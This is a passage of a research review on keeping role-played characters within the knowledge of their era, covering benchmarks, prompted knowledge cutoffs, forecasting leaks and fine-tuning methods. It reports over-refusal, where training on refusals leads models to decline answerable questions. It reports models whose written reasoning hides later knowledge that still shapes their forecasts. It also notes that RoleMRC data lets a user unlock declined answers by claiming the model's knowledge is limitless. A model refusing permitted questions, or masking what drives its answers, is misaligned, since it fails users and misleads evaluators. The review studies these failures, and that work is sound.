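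The judge's instructions are a useful template. They include a note on the scene in which Harry and Ron take an enchanted car to school. Under this note, first-year Harry must not know about the scene or say anything that reveals it. The judge reads the note, identifies the knowledge used in the reply, compares it with the note and explains its reasoning before giving a score of 0 or 1.

Judges may still score a character higher for leaking future knowledge than for declining to answer. Ahn and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo score personality on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the methods they tried on GPT-4 Turbo, the one whose characters revealed the future most often got the highest personality score, 6.55, while the two whose characters revealed it least got the lowest, 6.27 and 6.30. They suggest that characters show less personality when they profess ignorance. A Harry who describes his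 wedding has more opportunity to show personality than one who has never thought of marrying Ginny. The differences are small, but averaging personality and knowledge into one score would penalise successful refusals.

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge a separate yes-or-no question about whether each reply leaks, and to compare style only between replies that don't. When a judge compares two replies, it should be given them in both orders, as in Wu and colleagues' test, because judges can favour whichever comes first. A second judge from a different developer also helps. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 wrote the reference replies and also judged other models against them, so it may have favoured its own style. *From Facts to Insights* repeated its grading with Gemini 3 Pro, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

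### What the newer benchmarks add

The overall results of CHARM, Han and colleagues' benchmark of September 2026, combine two different kinds of question. Some ask a historical character about a modern concept, such as what he does when his smartphone battery dies. Others ask about a particular modern person or fictional character, such as when Shakespeare is asked who taught chess to Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*. This table gives the share of cases in which a model denied knowing of something and then, in another conversation, failed to decline a question about it.

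| Model | Modern concepts | Modern people and characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.2% | 30.1% |

The two newest models have almost stopped making this mistake on questions about modern concepts, but GPT-5.5 makes it more often than GPT-4o on questions about people. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about a particular person are harder to suppress than general concepts. The wording of the questions may also matter. The smartphone question is about Shakespeare's own habits and has no true answer to reveal, while the Beth Harmon question reads like an ordinary quiz question and lists the true answer among the options. Asking Shakespeare a factual question about smartphones would help distinguish between these explanations.

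CHARM doesn't measure needless refusals. Declining is the right response to every question in its main test, so a model that always declined would score 100%. A developer using it to choose a model would need to add questions the characters can answer.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests for both leaks and needless refusals. Its characters come from games, where the model often receives information that its character cannot perceive. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish has to say what they were talking about. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The score is the share of replies that mention the scene's secret minus the share that mention the twin's, so lucky guesses cancel out. In other versions the character can understand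 the speech, which shows whether a model that avoids leaks also withholds information its character could share.

On a scale where zero is perfect, eleven open models of up to 40 billion parameters scored 67 percentage points on speech that the character could not understand and 72 on speech it could not hear. When asked directly, most of them could correctly say what the character had perceived. The leading commercial models did much better, with GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scoring 1 point or less and Claude Opus 5.5 no more than 5.4. About 99% of the time, they also used the information the character was allowed to know. So a model can keep a boundary without over-refusing, at least when the prompt contains both the boundary and the secret. This doesn't show that the same models can suppress what they learned in training about the years after 1882.

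Changing only the layout of the scene information in the prompt raised Gemma-4-31B's score for unheard speech from 0 to 62 points. Several such changes at once raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21. Developers should therefore run the test with the exact prompt they will use in conversations with users.

Zhang's method of correcting for guesses is hard to apply to history, because a real event has no equally true alternative. Zhang's way of counting leaks is easy to reuse. A program searches each reply for the hidden object and place, and its results agreed with human graders on 773 of 782 replies. A similar program could check for presidents' names, but it would do worse with a simulated Darwin who described the double helix without using any of the expected words.

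FURINA shows why a general role-play score is not enough. Wu and colleagues tested 20 characters, half of them established and half newly invented, and measured hallucinations as well as performance. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it got an established character's facts wrong or contradicted the prompt, so the counts measure errors rather than leaks. Models with higher performance scores tended to hallucinate more. DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest model in Chinese and the second strongest for established English characters, where it hallucinated in 8.0% of replies. GPT-4o performed much worse on those English characters but hallucinated in only 2.0% of replies. Letting a model reason before replying usually improved its performance but often increased its hallucinations. When Qwen3-32B played established English characters, reasoning raised its hallucination rate from 6.7% to 13.7%.

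Wu and colleagues call this a trade-off between performance and reliability, but it has exceptions. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall performance in English and one of the lowest hallucination rates, 1.9% for established characters. Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors in Chinese when it reasoned first. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have a different balance. Still, a developer who picks a model for its lively role-play should measure its leaks separately.

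A famous name can also distort a test. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the name of the character being played with a placeholder, so that the model had to rely on the description. They put the name back before grading. On a Chinese test with scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for consistency with the character fell from 2.884 to 2.792. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 3.251 to 3.229, and Llama-3.1-405B's did not fall. On a second test, in Chinese and English, a model judge preferred the replies written with the name more often than those written without it.

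Peng and Chen conclude that names give models information that the description lacks. The effect on the first test is small, perhaps because their method hides so little about who the character is. An anonymous boy whose profile lists Ron and Hermione as friends is easy to identify, and an anonymous naturalist who sailed on the *Beagle* would be about as easy.

They measured how well models stayed in character, not whether they leaked, but a developer could use the same method to check a knowledge card. If a model playing Darwin declines the question about Mendel's ratios when the prompt names Darwin but answers it when the name is removed, it was relying on what it learned about Darwin in training, not on the card. The same kind of card might then fail for an obscure botanist about whom the model learned nothing.

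## Telling the model in its prompt what the character cannot know

The easiest way to set the limits of a character's knowledge is to write them into the prompt. A developer needs no training data or access to the model's weights, and can correct a mistake in a minute. The shortest prompt only names the character, so the model has to infer what that person knew.

### Naming the character and nothing else

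Bai and colleagues tried such a prompt on their 100 historical figures, including Oscar Wilde, Marie Curie and Richard Feynman. Some of their questions about US presidents identified the president by number, such as the 46th, so the model had to know when that president served, and others gave a year. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and two commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

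A model that kept to the boundary would have declined every question about the years after the character's death. Llama declined 18.7% of them and Claude 9.6%, while Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano declined under 3%. Llama still supplied an answer 93.8% of the time, and more than half of its refusals came with one attached, as when Marie Curie asked her husband. (He was an odd person to ask, since Pierre Curie died in 1906, 28 years before she did.)

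The prompt told the model to play the role, but also to "only output the answer to the questions". A model that takes this literally has little room to say that Curie would not know. The models would probably have declined more often without this line, which few developers would put in a prompt for a game or a lesson. How much more often is unclear, because every version of the prompt used for these questions included it.

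Playing a role also made the answers less accurate. Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano each lost about 8 points from a perfect score, while Claude lost very little. Accuracy also fell when the models played six living people, including Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, so the character's death isn't the cause.

### Dating the event, recalling the death and comparing the two

To judge whether a character could have known about an event, a model has to work out when the event happened, recall when the character died, and compare the two dates. Bai and colleagues tried to find which of these steps models do poorly. They studied mainly Llama, asking it direct questions and training probes on its activations.

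The problem is unlikely to be that the model doesn't know when the event happened. Half of the question types state the year, and the model could name every president when it wasn't playing a character.

Llama recalls the year of a character's death less reliably. When asked in the role what year it had died, it was right in 84% of the replies that did not decline. Outside the role, it was right about 91% of the time, so even then it would put the boundary in the wrong place for nearly one character in ten.

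For the comparison, Bai and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. One used the model's activations to classify people as dead or alive, with 1,000 people in each group. It was nearly 100% accurate when the model was asked to describe the person, but only about 85% accurate when the model was told that it was the person. The other kind predicted whether the person was dead in a particular year, which is much closer to the information the model needs. These probes were less accurate the nearer the year was to the death, both in the role and outside it. This fits the finding that Claude and Llama gradually began to decline questions around the year of death.

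The first of these results has another possible explanation. When Bai and colleagues asked Llama whether it was dead or alive, it gave the factually correct answer 100% of the time outside the role and 88.9% of the time within it. But a model playing Marilyn Monroe is playing the part well when it says she is alive. The weaker "dead" signal in the activations could likewise come from portraying a living person rather than from losing track of the facts.

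The result for particular years is harder to dismiss because it also appears outside the role. But each of those probes was trained on only about 370 examples, and a simple classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Still, the answers to the direct question about the year of death support the same conclusion, and they suggest an easy remedy, putting the year in the prompt.

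### A stricter prompt

In their second prompt, Bai and colleagues tell the model to "limit your knowledge to information available up to the persona's death year". They then ask it to compare the persona's death year with the year of the event, and tell it that "If the year of the event is after your death, you should abstain". If the event came before the death, the model should answer correctly. They keep the instruction to output only the answer.

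The effect was large in all four models. The table shows how often each model declined questions about years after the character's death, how often it still answered them, and how much conditional accuracy it lost compared with the plain prompt. The figures for questions still answered are calculated from the reported changes.

| Model | Declined, plain prompt | Gain with the stricter prompt | Still answered | Conditional accuracy lost |
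|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% | 75.5 points | about 10% | 6.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 88.4 points | at least 15% | 7.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | under 3% | 66.1 points | over 30% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | under 3% | 87.4 points | over 21% | 13.7 points |

With just one paragraph added to its prompt, Llama declined about 94% of the questions it should have declined, and only 4.7% of its refusals also gave an answer. Claude more often did both. It declined about 98% of the time, but at least 15% of its replies contained an answer, so at least 13% must have declined and answered.

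Even Llama's 10% leak rate is too high for a long conversation, since it gives about an 88% chance of at least one leak in 20 such questions.

### Why the answers became less accurate

Bai and colleagues think accuracy falls because a model playing a role has to reconcile its ordinary knowledge of dates with the character's life, which distorts its internal timeline. On their account, a stricter prompt immerses the model more deeply in the role and distorts the timeline further. If so, a developer cannot make the model both reliably decline questions beyond the character's knowledge and accurately answer the rest.

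Bai and colleagues' evidence comes from a probe that estimates a year from the model's activations. On questions about presidents' terms, the probe's typical error (root mean square) rose from 2.6 years outside the role to 10.8 years in the role for Llama, and from 2.2 to 5.4 years for Gemma. To see whether the problem extended beyond presidents, they also asked the models whether particular artworks came out in particular years. Llama's accuracy on these yes-or-no questions fell from 85.0% to 38.6% in the role, and Gemma's fell from 93.0% to 81.8%.

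If a distorted timeline caused the mistakes, larger distortions should go with larger losses. In Llama, they do the opposite:

| Questions | Increase in the probe's error | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 8.2 years | about 8 points |
| Artworks | 0.4 years | 46.4 points |

An extra error of less than five months can hardly account for a loss of 46 points. The score of 38.6% is also suspicious because random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, and a less precise sense of time should move a model towards that score, not below it. The character may have answered "no" because it had never heard of the work. The artworks used to train the probe date from 1950 to 2020, and many of the characters died before or during that period. If the yes-or-no questions covered the same years, some of the answers marked wrong may have been in character.

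The probe for presidents had a larger error when the model was playing a character, but some of that error may come from a harder test. In that setting, Bai and colleagues tested the probe on characters that were not in its training data, whereas without a role it did not have to generalise across characters.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop in conditional accuracy under the stricter prompt is that the measure counts only replies that do not decline, and the stricter prompt changes which replies those are. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about the years after a character's death and gets 92 right. Under a stricter prompt it declines 90 of them, of which it would have got 84 right and 6 wrong. The ten answers it still gives are the same as before, eight right and two wrong, but conditional accuracy has fallen from 92% to 80%.

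This could well happen in practice. A model that misjudges when a president served may, for that reason, both fail to decline a question and name the wrong president in its answer. Confused replies would then be over-represented among those that remain. The effect could also run the other way if the model mostly declined hard questions. A tester could settle the matter by comparing the two prompts only on questions that the model answered under both. Until someone does so, the loss justifies checking a character's answers about its own lifetime, but it is only weak evidence that a firm boundary must make those answers worse.

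### Asking a model to forget everything after a date

This kind of instruction does not need to include a role. Researchers who want to test models on past events often use a prompted knowledge cutoff, which asks a model to act as if it knew nothing after a stated date. A typical wording is "Assume you are an AI with a knowledge cutoff of December 31, 2020." These experiments ask about much more than US presidents, and they show which kinds of knowledge an instruction can keep a model from using.

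*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of question. The first asked directly about something that had changed, such as who the US president was. The second asked for the meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, when it could only mean the sound of a clock. The third asked about something that a later event had changed, but did not mention the event. For example, with a cutoff of 2018, a model should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

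DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the direct questions and 70.0% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the questions that depended on an unmentioned event. This is probably because a direct question mentions what the model should suppress. A question about the Olympics doesn't mention a pandemic, so the model has to connect the date it learned to an event it should suppress.

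However, the size of this difference depends heavily on the test. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused the questions and one of the prompts, but kept only direct and dependent questions that every model in the study could answer without a cutoff. GPT-4o then succeeded on 64.7% of the direct questions, down from 85.5%, and on 56.7% of the dependent ones, up from 14.4%. Both figures for dependent questions count any change of answer as a success. When the model also had to choose the answer that fitted the cutoff, it succeeded on 50.5%. Under the basic prompt, all three models still did better on direct questions, but the gap was much smaller than in the earlier results.

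Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, also did better on the dependent questions. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, while the two ordinary models succeeded on at most about 20%. But when Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success by the stricter measure fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff.

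A much shorter addition worked better. When GPT-4o first restated its cutoff in one sentence, its success on the dependent questions rose to 64.6%. Success reached 66.4% when the model also recalled a relevant fact with its year before answering. Asai and colleagues think a model is more likely to keep to a limit throughout its reply if it has stated the limit itself than if only the user has.

Their other test is closer to historical role-play. It uses 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and the question is whether an event of a given name has ever occurred. Llama-3.3-70B could correctly date every one. When a basic prompt set the cutoff nine years before the event, the model still answered "yes" about a quarter of the time. When the cutoff fell in the same year as the event, it answered "yes" about a third of the time, though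 the right answer is less obvious there because someone living in 1789 could know about much of that year. When the model first restated the cutoff and recalled a dated fact, it correctly answered "no" about 90% of the time at every gap between cutoff and event.

A larger gap between the cutoff and the event reduces leaks only slightly. Even a medieval character may still reveal knowledge of the modern world, particularly when the question names the event and the model only has to agree.

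### Simulated ignorance in forecasting

Forecasting is a demanding test of a knowledge cutoff because a forecaster, unlike a character, has to give a number and cannot decline the question. Knowledge from after the cutoff can still make that number too accurate, even if it never appears in the wording of the reply. Economists and other forecasters want to measure how well a model predicts by asking it about events whose outcomes they already know, which only works if the model can ignore those outcomes.

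Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. For 201 questions, the outcome came before the end of every model's training data, so the models had to simulate ignorance. The outcomes of the other 276 came after the training data ended, so the models could not have known them. If the instruction had worked, the models should have forecast both sets about equally well.

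The models did much better on the questions whose outcomes they had probably seen. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. Human forecasters had found the sets about equally hard, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, averaged 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, averaged 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen, they scored about the same.

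The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to whether they were using later knowledge. Sometimes the leak was obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a country would join NATO in 2023 because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified its membership. But the reasoning models still had a larger gap than the other models, 0.097 compared with 0.067 on the Brier scale, even though their written reasoning complied with the cutoff 98.8% of the time.

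In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' written reasons for 1,942 forecasts into separate claims. They weighted each claim by how much it moved the forecast and checked whether it relied on later information. When the models were given only an instruction about the date, leaked claims made up 5.2% of the total weight for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Explicit leaks are therefore uncommon in what these models write, but the method can't detect knowledge that shapes a forecast without appearing in the written reasons. A self-review step cut Qwen's share to 1.6%, while its accuracy only fell from 80.5% to 79.9%. Either the leaked claims had contributed little, or the model kept using later information without mentioning it.

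Economic forecasts also suggest that models keep using knowledge they are told to ignore. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in various quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after, but only 40% for quarters after its training data ended. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, likewise found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard benchmarks when a prompt simulated a past date but were largely inaccurate in real time.

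Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested the instruction without waiting for new data. They gave a model the same interest rate, growth and inflation figures twice, once with the true date, such as May 2005, and once with a date in 2030. Both prompts forbade using any knowledge from after May 2002 apart from those figures. A model that followed the instruction should have made much the same forecast each time. The forecasts from Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed with the date, most of all around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model might fail the test for other reasons, such as treating the stated date as the cutoff. But it is hard to explain why the differences were largest around those two events unless the models were using information about them.

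Knowledge of famous events seems to be the hardest to suppress. In Li and colleagues' tests, the cutoff instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics, which receive far more coverage. A result from Han and colleagues may have the same cause. Their models denied knowledge and then failed to decline in more than half of the cases for Spanish characters but in under 40% for Korean ones, although the differences varied widely between models. This is a problem for developers because users are most likely to ask a historical figure about famous things.

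Role-play is more forgiving than forecasting in one way. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a worse forecast would not prove that a model had forgotten anything, since it might only be playing a worse forecaster. That possibility makes the method unusable for an economist, but a game designer wants the model to play the part. A simulated diplomat of 1913 only needs to sound as uncertain about the coming year as real diplomats were.

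Such a character can still reveal knowledge of later events without naming them. The diplomat might never mention the First World War, yet predict with suspicious confidence that a crisis in the Balkans will draw in every great power. A search for forbidden names or dates would miss this, so a tester would do better to ask the character for predictions and compare them with what people of the time wrote in letters and newspapers.

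### Writing the instruction

A developer could borrow most of Bai and colleagues' stricter prompt, but it gives the character its year of death, which invites replies such as "I died in 1962". For Darwin, a prompt could instead read "It is March 1882, and you are at home in Kent", which sets nearly the same boundary without telling him that he is about to die. The developer could also adapt this prompt for point-in-time role-play by changing only the date, for example to 1858.

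The rule that the model should correctly answer questions about events before the character's death is a bigger problem. Under this rule, Darwin would explain Mendel's pea experiments and correct his own mistakes about heredity. The rule does no harm when every question concerns a president, but a prompt for Darwin needs the exceptions from the knowledge card as well as the date.

Those exceptions should name the topic without revealing its content. "Darwin has not read Mendel's paper on peas" is safer than a note that he does not know Mendel found a three-to-one ratio, because the note puts the answer in the prompt. Zhang's tests with game characters showed that small and medium-sized open models are especially likely to reveal such information.

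The prompt should also say what declining looks like. Since models often refuse and then answer, it should tell the model to express ignorance or curiosity in the character's voice and not to add the answer afterwards, whether as a guess or as something a husband said. It should omit the instruction to output only the answer. The prompt could also have the model restate the date and the character's limits before each reply, in text the user does not see. This is easy enough to try, although Asai and colleagues tested it on cutoffs rather than characters.

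## Training on scenes in which the character does not understand the question

A prompt has to state a character's limits in every conversation, and the model may still go beyond them. Fine-tuning on examples in which the character doesn't understand a question can teach the model to respond this way without such instructions. Shao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with Character-LLM, and later methods mostly add to it or change how the examples are made.

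### From a biography to a trained model

Shao and colleagues trained a separate model for each of nine characters, including Socrates, Cleopatra and Voldemort. They divided each character's Wikipedia article into passages about different periods of the character's life. GPT-3.5 read one passage at a time and listed 20 scenes that could have happened in that period, each with a place and a short background. It then wrote each scene as a script in which the main character thinks and speaks and everyone else only speaks. In one Beethoven scene, his teacher Tobias Pfeiffer wakes him to practise, and the boy thinks he would sometimes like to be a normal child. In another, Beethoven and Haydn quarrel over how to play a piece. GPT-3.5 made up these conversations, so the training data mixes recorded facts with plausible fiction.

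The scenes numbered from about 1,400 for Cleopatra to 2,200 for Martin Luther King Jr. and averaged about 470 words. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on each character's scenes so that one character's knowledge would not appear in another's lines. Training took about an hour per character on eight A100 processors and went through the scenes up to ten times.

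These scenes say a lot about Beethoven's life, but nobody in them asks about Python, so a model trained only on them has no examples of how Beethoven would react to such a question.

### Protective scenes

Shao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write protective scenes, which are conversations between the character and a stranger with a random name, such as Lily or Miles. The stranger repeatedly and subtly tries to make the character say something the real person would not have said. The stranger might ask about a relationship that never existed or an object from a later era. The character responds with ignorance and bewilderment, and may lose its temper if the real person would have. Each character had fewer than 100 of these scenes, about 7% of the smallest training set and under 5% of the largest.

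In an invented protective scene set in March 1882, a visitor called Miles asks Darwin whether the double helix surprised him. Darwin, who has written a book on climbing plants, assumes the helix belongs to one and asks which plant Miles means. Miles says he means the molecule, and that Darwin must have seen the X-ray photograph. Darwin has sat for several photographers but says he has never heard of that kind of picture. Miles asks him to guess how the two strands fit together. Darwin answers that he can't guess about something he can't picture, and offers to show Miles his earthworms instead.

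During training, the model reads the scene up to one of Darwin's replies and adjusts its weights to make the words of that reply more probable. If x is the scene so far and the reply consists of the words w₁ to wₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −[log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

This formula doesn't refer to dates or to what Darwin knew. The model could reduce the loss by learning either that discoveries made after 1882 puzzle him or that he is puzzled whenever a pushy visitor uses a technical term. In the second case, it would decline a pushy question about pangenesis, Darwin's own hypothesis, and might answer a polite one about television.

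The loss also does little to make the model forget the facts, since producing a different reply is enough to lower it. Shao and colleagues call their aim "knowledge forgetting", but they also describe the trained models as "pretending to be unaware", which is closer to what the training rewards.

### How well protective scenes work

The best evidence for protective scenes comes from a test in which Shao and colleagues asked two versions of their Beethoven model about writing a quick sort in Python. The version trained without protective scenes answered the question, despite training on well over a thousand scenes of Beethoven's life. The version trained with them expressed puzzlement instead. This comparison isolates the effect of the protective scenes, but it consists of one question to one character.

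Shao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate the models' answers to interview questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Their models scored higher than Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two prompted models of the same size, at avoiding knowledge the character would not have. Their overall performance was comparable to ChatGPT's. But all the trained models in this comparison had learned from both ordinary and protective scenes, so the ratings can't show how much the protective scenes contributed. Ahn and colleagues found that few of the questions tested the limits of a character's knowledge. GPT-3.5 had also written the training scenes, and may have given higher ratings to replies that resembled its own writing.

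Shao and colleagues conclude that a few protective scenes make the model decline new provoking questions without harming the rest of its performance. They support this mainly with example replies, which they consider more informative than ratings, but the examples are mixed. Asked how he felt on his last plane journey, their Newton says that he has never taken a plane and that such a thing does not exist in his time. He doesn't describe flying, but he also doesn't seem puzzled about what a plane is.

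When the interviewer asks Spartacus about the car he drove yesterday, he describes a chariot pulled by two horses and complains that it was expensive to maintain. He doesn't seem to be guessing at the word's meaning, though a chariot would be a fair guess. Voldemort names *The Wizard of Oz* as his favourite film and says that it reminds him of finding his true home. This is a very strange answer for Voldemort, but it isn't an anachronism, because he was a boy in a London orphanage in the 1930s and the film came out in 1939.

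Protective scenes can change a model's behaviour, and they probably generalise to some extent. Measuring the leak rate on many questions, with and without the scenes, would have been much more convincing. Tang and colleagues later tested protective training and a newer method called DITTO on questions designed to provoke failures, and many of the questions still did.

### Questions meant for someone else

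Training one model per character is impractical for a service with thousands of characters. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for training a single model to play any of them. The model writes its own training dialogues, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model for it to imitate.

Lu and colleagues collected 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. They gave the model the profiles of two characters at a time and had it write three questions that one could answer and the other could not, because of era, occupation, age or some other limit. For each question, the model also had to explain why only one of them could answer. In one example, Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* is asked about the television series *Family Guy*.

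The model then wrote the character's reply using the full profile and an instruction to refuse unsuitable questions in the character's voice. Before training, Lu and colleagues removed the profile and left only a very brief introduction, so the model learned to produce such replies without the profile.

DITTO has an advantage over protective scenes because each of its questions is one that some character can answer. In protective scenes, a question about software is always one the character shouldn't be able to answer. In DITTO's data, a programmer can answer it but Beethoven can't, so the model has to consider whom it is playing. A weakness is that DITTO also instructed the character to explain its refusal step by step. This invites replies such as "that was invented long after my death", which show knowledge the character shouldn't have.

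Lu and colleagues tested four sizes of the open model Qwen on 100 characters that were not in the training data. People marked which questions each character could answer, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the model had declined. The table shows how accurately the models declined before and after training.

| Model | English, before | English, after | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | Both, before | Both, after |
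|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 63% | 75% | 67% | 71% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 71% | 85% | 69% | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Qwen 14B | 68% | 85% | 67% | 74% | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen 72B | 68% | 87% | 66% | 73% | 67% | 82% |

Training helped every model in English, by 12 to 19 percentage points. In Chinese, the gains were much smaller, and the 7B model got worse. The method also looks better than it is because Lu and colleagues started with versions of Qwen from which they had removed all role-play training. Mistral-7B, with only a prompt, scored 79% overall, higher than the trained Qwen model of the same size. A developer might therefore gain as much by choosing a different base model.

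In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues instructed the untrained 1.8B model to refuse unsuitable questions, and it scored 73%, the same as after training. It scored 79% when also given the character's profile. For this model at least, training saved space in the prompt but didn't improve on a good instruction.

Lu and colleagues also trained models of each size on dialogues written by models of the other sizes. The trained models kept up their character's identity more consistently than the model that wrote the dialogues, even when that model was weak. They were worse at declining questions, probably because the model that wrote the dialogues had a profile showing the character's limits, while the trained models had to recall those limits from their own knowledge. Larger models also learned more from the same dialogues, so a small model trained on a large model's refusals may copy the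 character's manner convincingly and still decline the wrong questions.

Some of the training questions were also wrong. People checked 400 of them and found that larger models wrote better questions, but even the 72B model made noticeable mistakes. If the character could have answered a supposedly unanswerable question, training on the refusal teaches the model to refuse too often.

### Adding thoughts and attempts

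Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Before Speaking*, extended the Character-LLM recipe by adding a written thought before each of the character's replies, about the situation and its relationship with the speaker. They also added a small number of dialogues with indirect questions about things beyond the character's knowledge. They point out that a model playing Beethoven might deny knowing what an airplane is but still describe his thoughts on a morning flight to New York before the premiere of his Ninth Symphony. They produced the indirect questions by asking a language model to imagine that it was disgusted by a group of online impersonators and wanted to trick them into a mistake.

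GPT-4o rated how well the models avoided knowledge the character would not have, on a scale from 1 to 7. The trained version of Llama 3 8B scored 6.90, compared with 6.70 for a Llama 3 model with only a prompt and 6.74 for Character-LLM. All three scores are close to the maximum, so the test can't show much of a difference between the models.

The team then removed the dialogues about unknown things from the training data, and the score for adaptability, which includes reacting to questions outside the character's scope, fell from 6.30 to 5.63. Without the thoughts, it fell to 5.68. The score for logical thinking fell from 6.45 to 4.79 without the dialogues and to 4.70 without the thoughts. It would be odd if a few refusals mattered as much to the character's logic as all of its thoughts, so GPT-4o may have been judging general quality in both scores. The team did not report how these removals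 affected the score for avoiding unknown knowledge, which would have been the most relevant result.

Zhang's results also give reason to doubt that thinking helps with boundaries in general. Zhang tested game characters on what they could see and hear, and found that letting a model think before it replied rarely reduced leaks. However, those models had not been trained on examples of a character's thoughts, and such training may make a difference.

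*RoleMRC* (2025) adds attempting an answer as an option between answering and declining. In its training data, a model playing a role reads a passage and then answers a question about it, refuses, or attempts an answer, depending on what the passage contains and what the role is able to do. The roles are invented modern people, so the data has little to do with historical eras. But a historical character needs the same option, as when someone asks Herbert Simon about the muon neutrino.

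Some of the *RoleMRC* data would be harmful for training a model to play a historical character. It trains the model to answer questions it would otherwise decline when someone tells it that its knowledge is limitless. This makes sense for teaching a model to follow instructions, but a user could exploit it to get a model playing Darwin to explain DNA.

### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning, as in Character-LLM, shows the model only good replies, while preference training shows it a good and a bad reply to the same question. If Marilyn Monroe is asked about the 41st US president, the good reply could express puzzlement, and the bad one could decline to answer and then name George H.W. Bush. Preference training seems well suited to correcting refusals that reveal the answer, because the two replies can be identical except for the part that reveals it.

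The most common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. If p(y⁺) and p(y⁻) are the probabilities that the model gives to the good and bad replies, and p₀ stands for the same probabilities before this training, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to the preference. The loss falls whenever the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

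In *RoleMRC*, preference training after supervised fine-tuning raised the score for respecting the role's knowledge boundary from 67.83% to 74.67% for a Llama model and from 70.50% to 72.83% for a Qwen model. Both models still failed on about a quarter of the test.

One problem with training on pairs of replies is that the good reply can become more likely relative to the bad one without becoming more likely overall. For example, a model might start with a 2% chance of giving the puzzled reply and a 20% chance of giving the leak, and end with chances of 1% and 0.1%. The loss has fallen a long way, but the puzzled reply is half as likely as before, and nearly all the probability is now on replies outside the pair, some of which may also be leaks.

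*ACTOR* (2026), which concerns characters in novels, describes this weakness and corrects it by also training the model directly on the good reply. Its method gives the model only the story so far, as point-in-time role-play requires. The good reply is what the character did next, and the bad replies are things the character would not have done, matched to the good reply in length and format.

This matching is especially important for refusals. If every good reply is a short expression of ignorance and every bad one is a long explanation, the model may learn only to be brief. Some pairs should therefore have a good answer as the preferred reply and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly uses preference training for models that answer questions about images, because supervised training on refusals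 alone often causes over-refusal.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *RAIDEN-R1* (2025) explains that role-play is hard to score because many replies to the same question can be in character, so there is no single right answer to check against. It therefore collects questions on which models often lose track of their role and rewards features of the reply that a rule can check. It reports better robustness than supervised fine-tuning. This approach suits many boundary questions because a program can easily detect whether Monroe has named a president, though it can't so easily tell whether she expresses her ignorance in her own voice.

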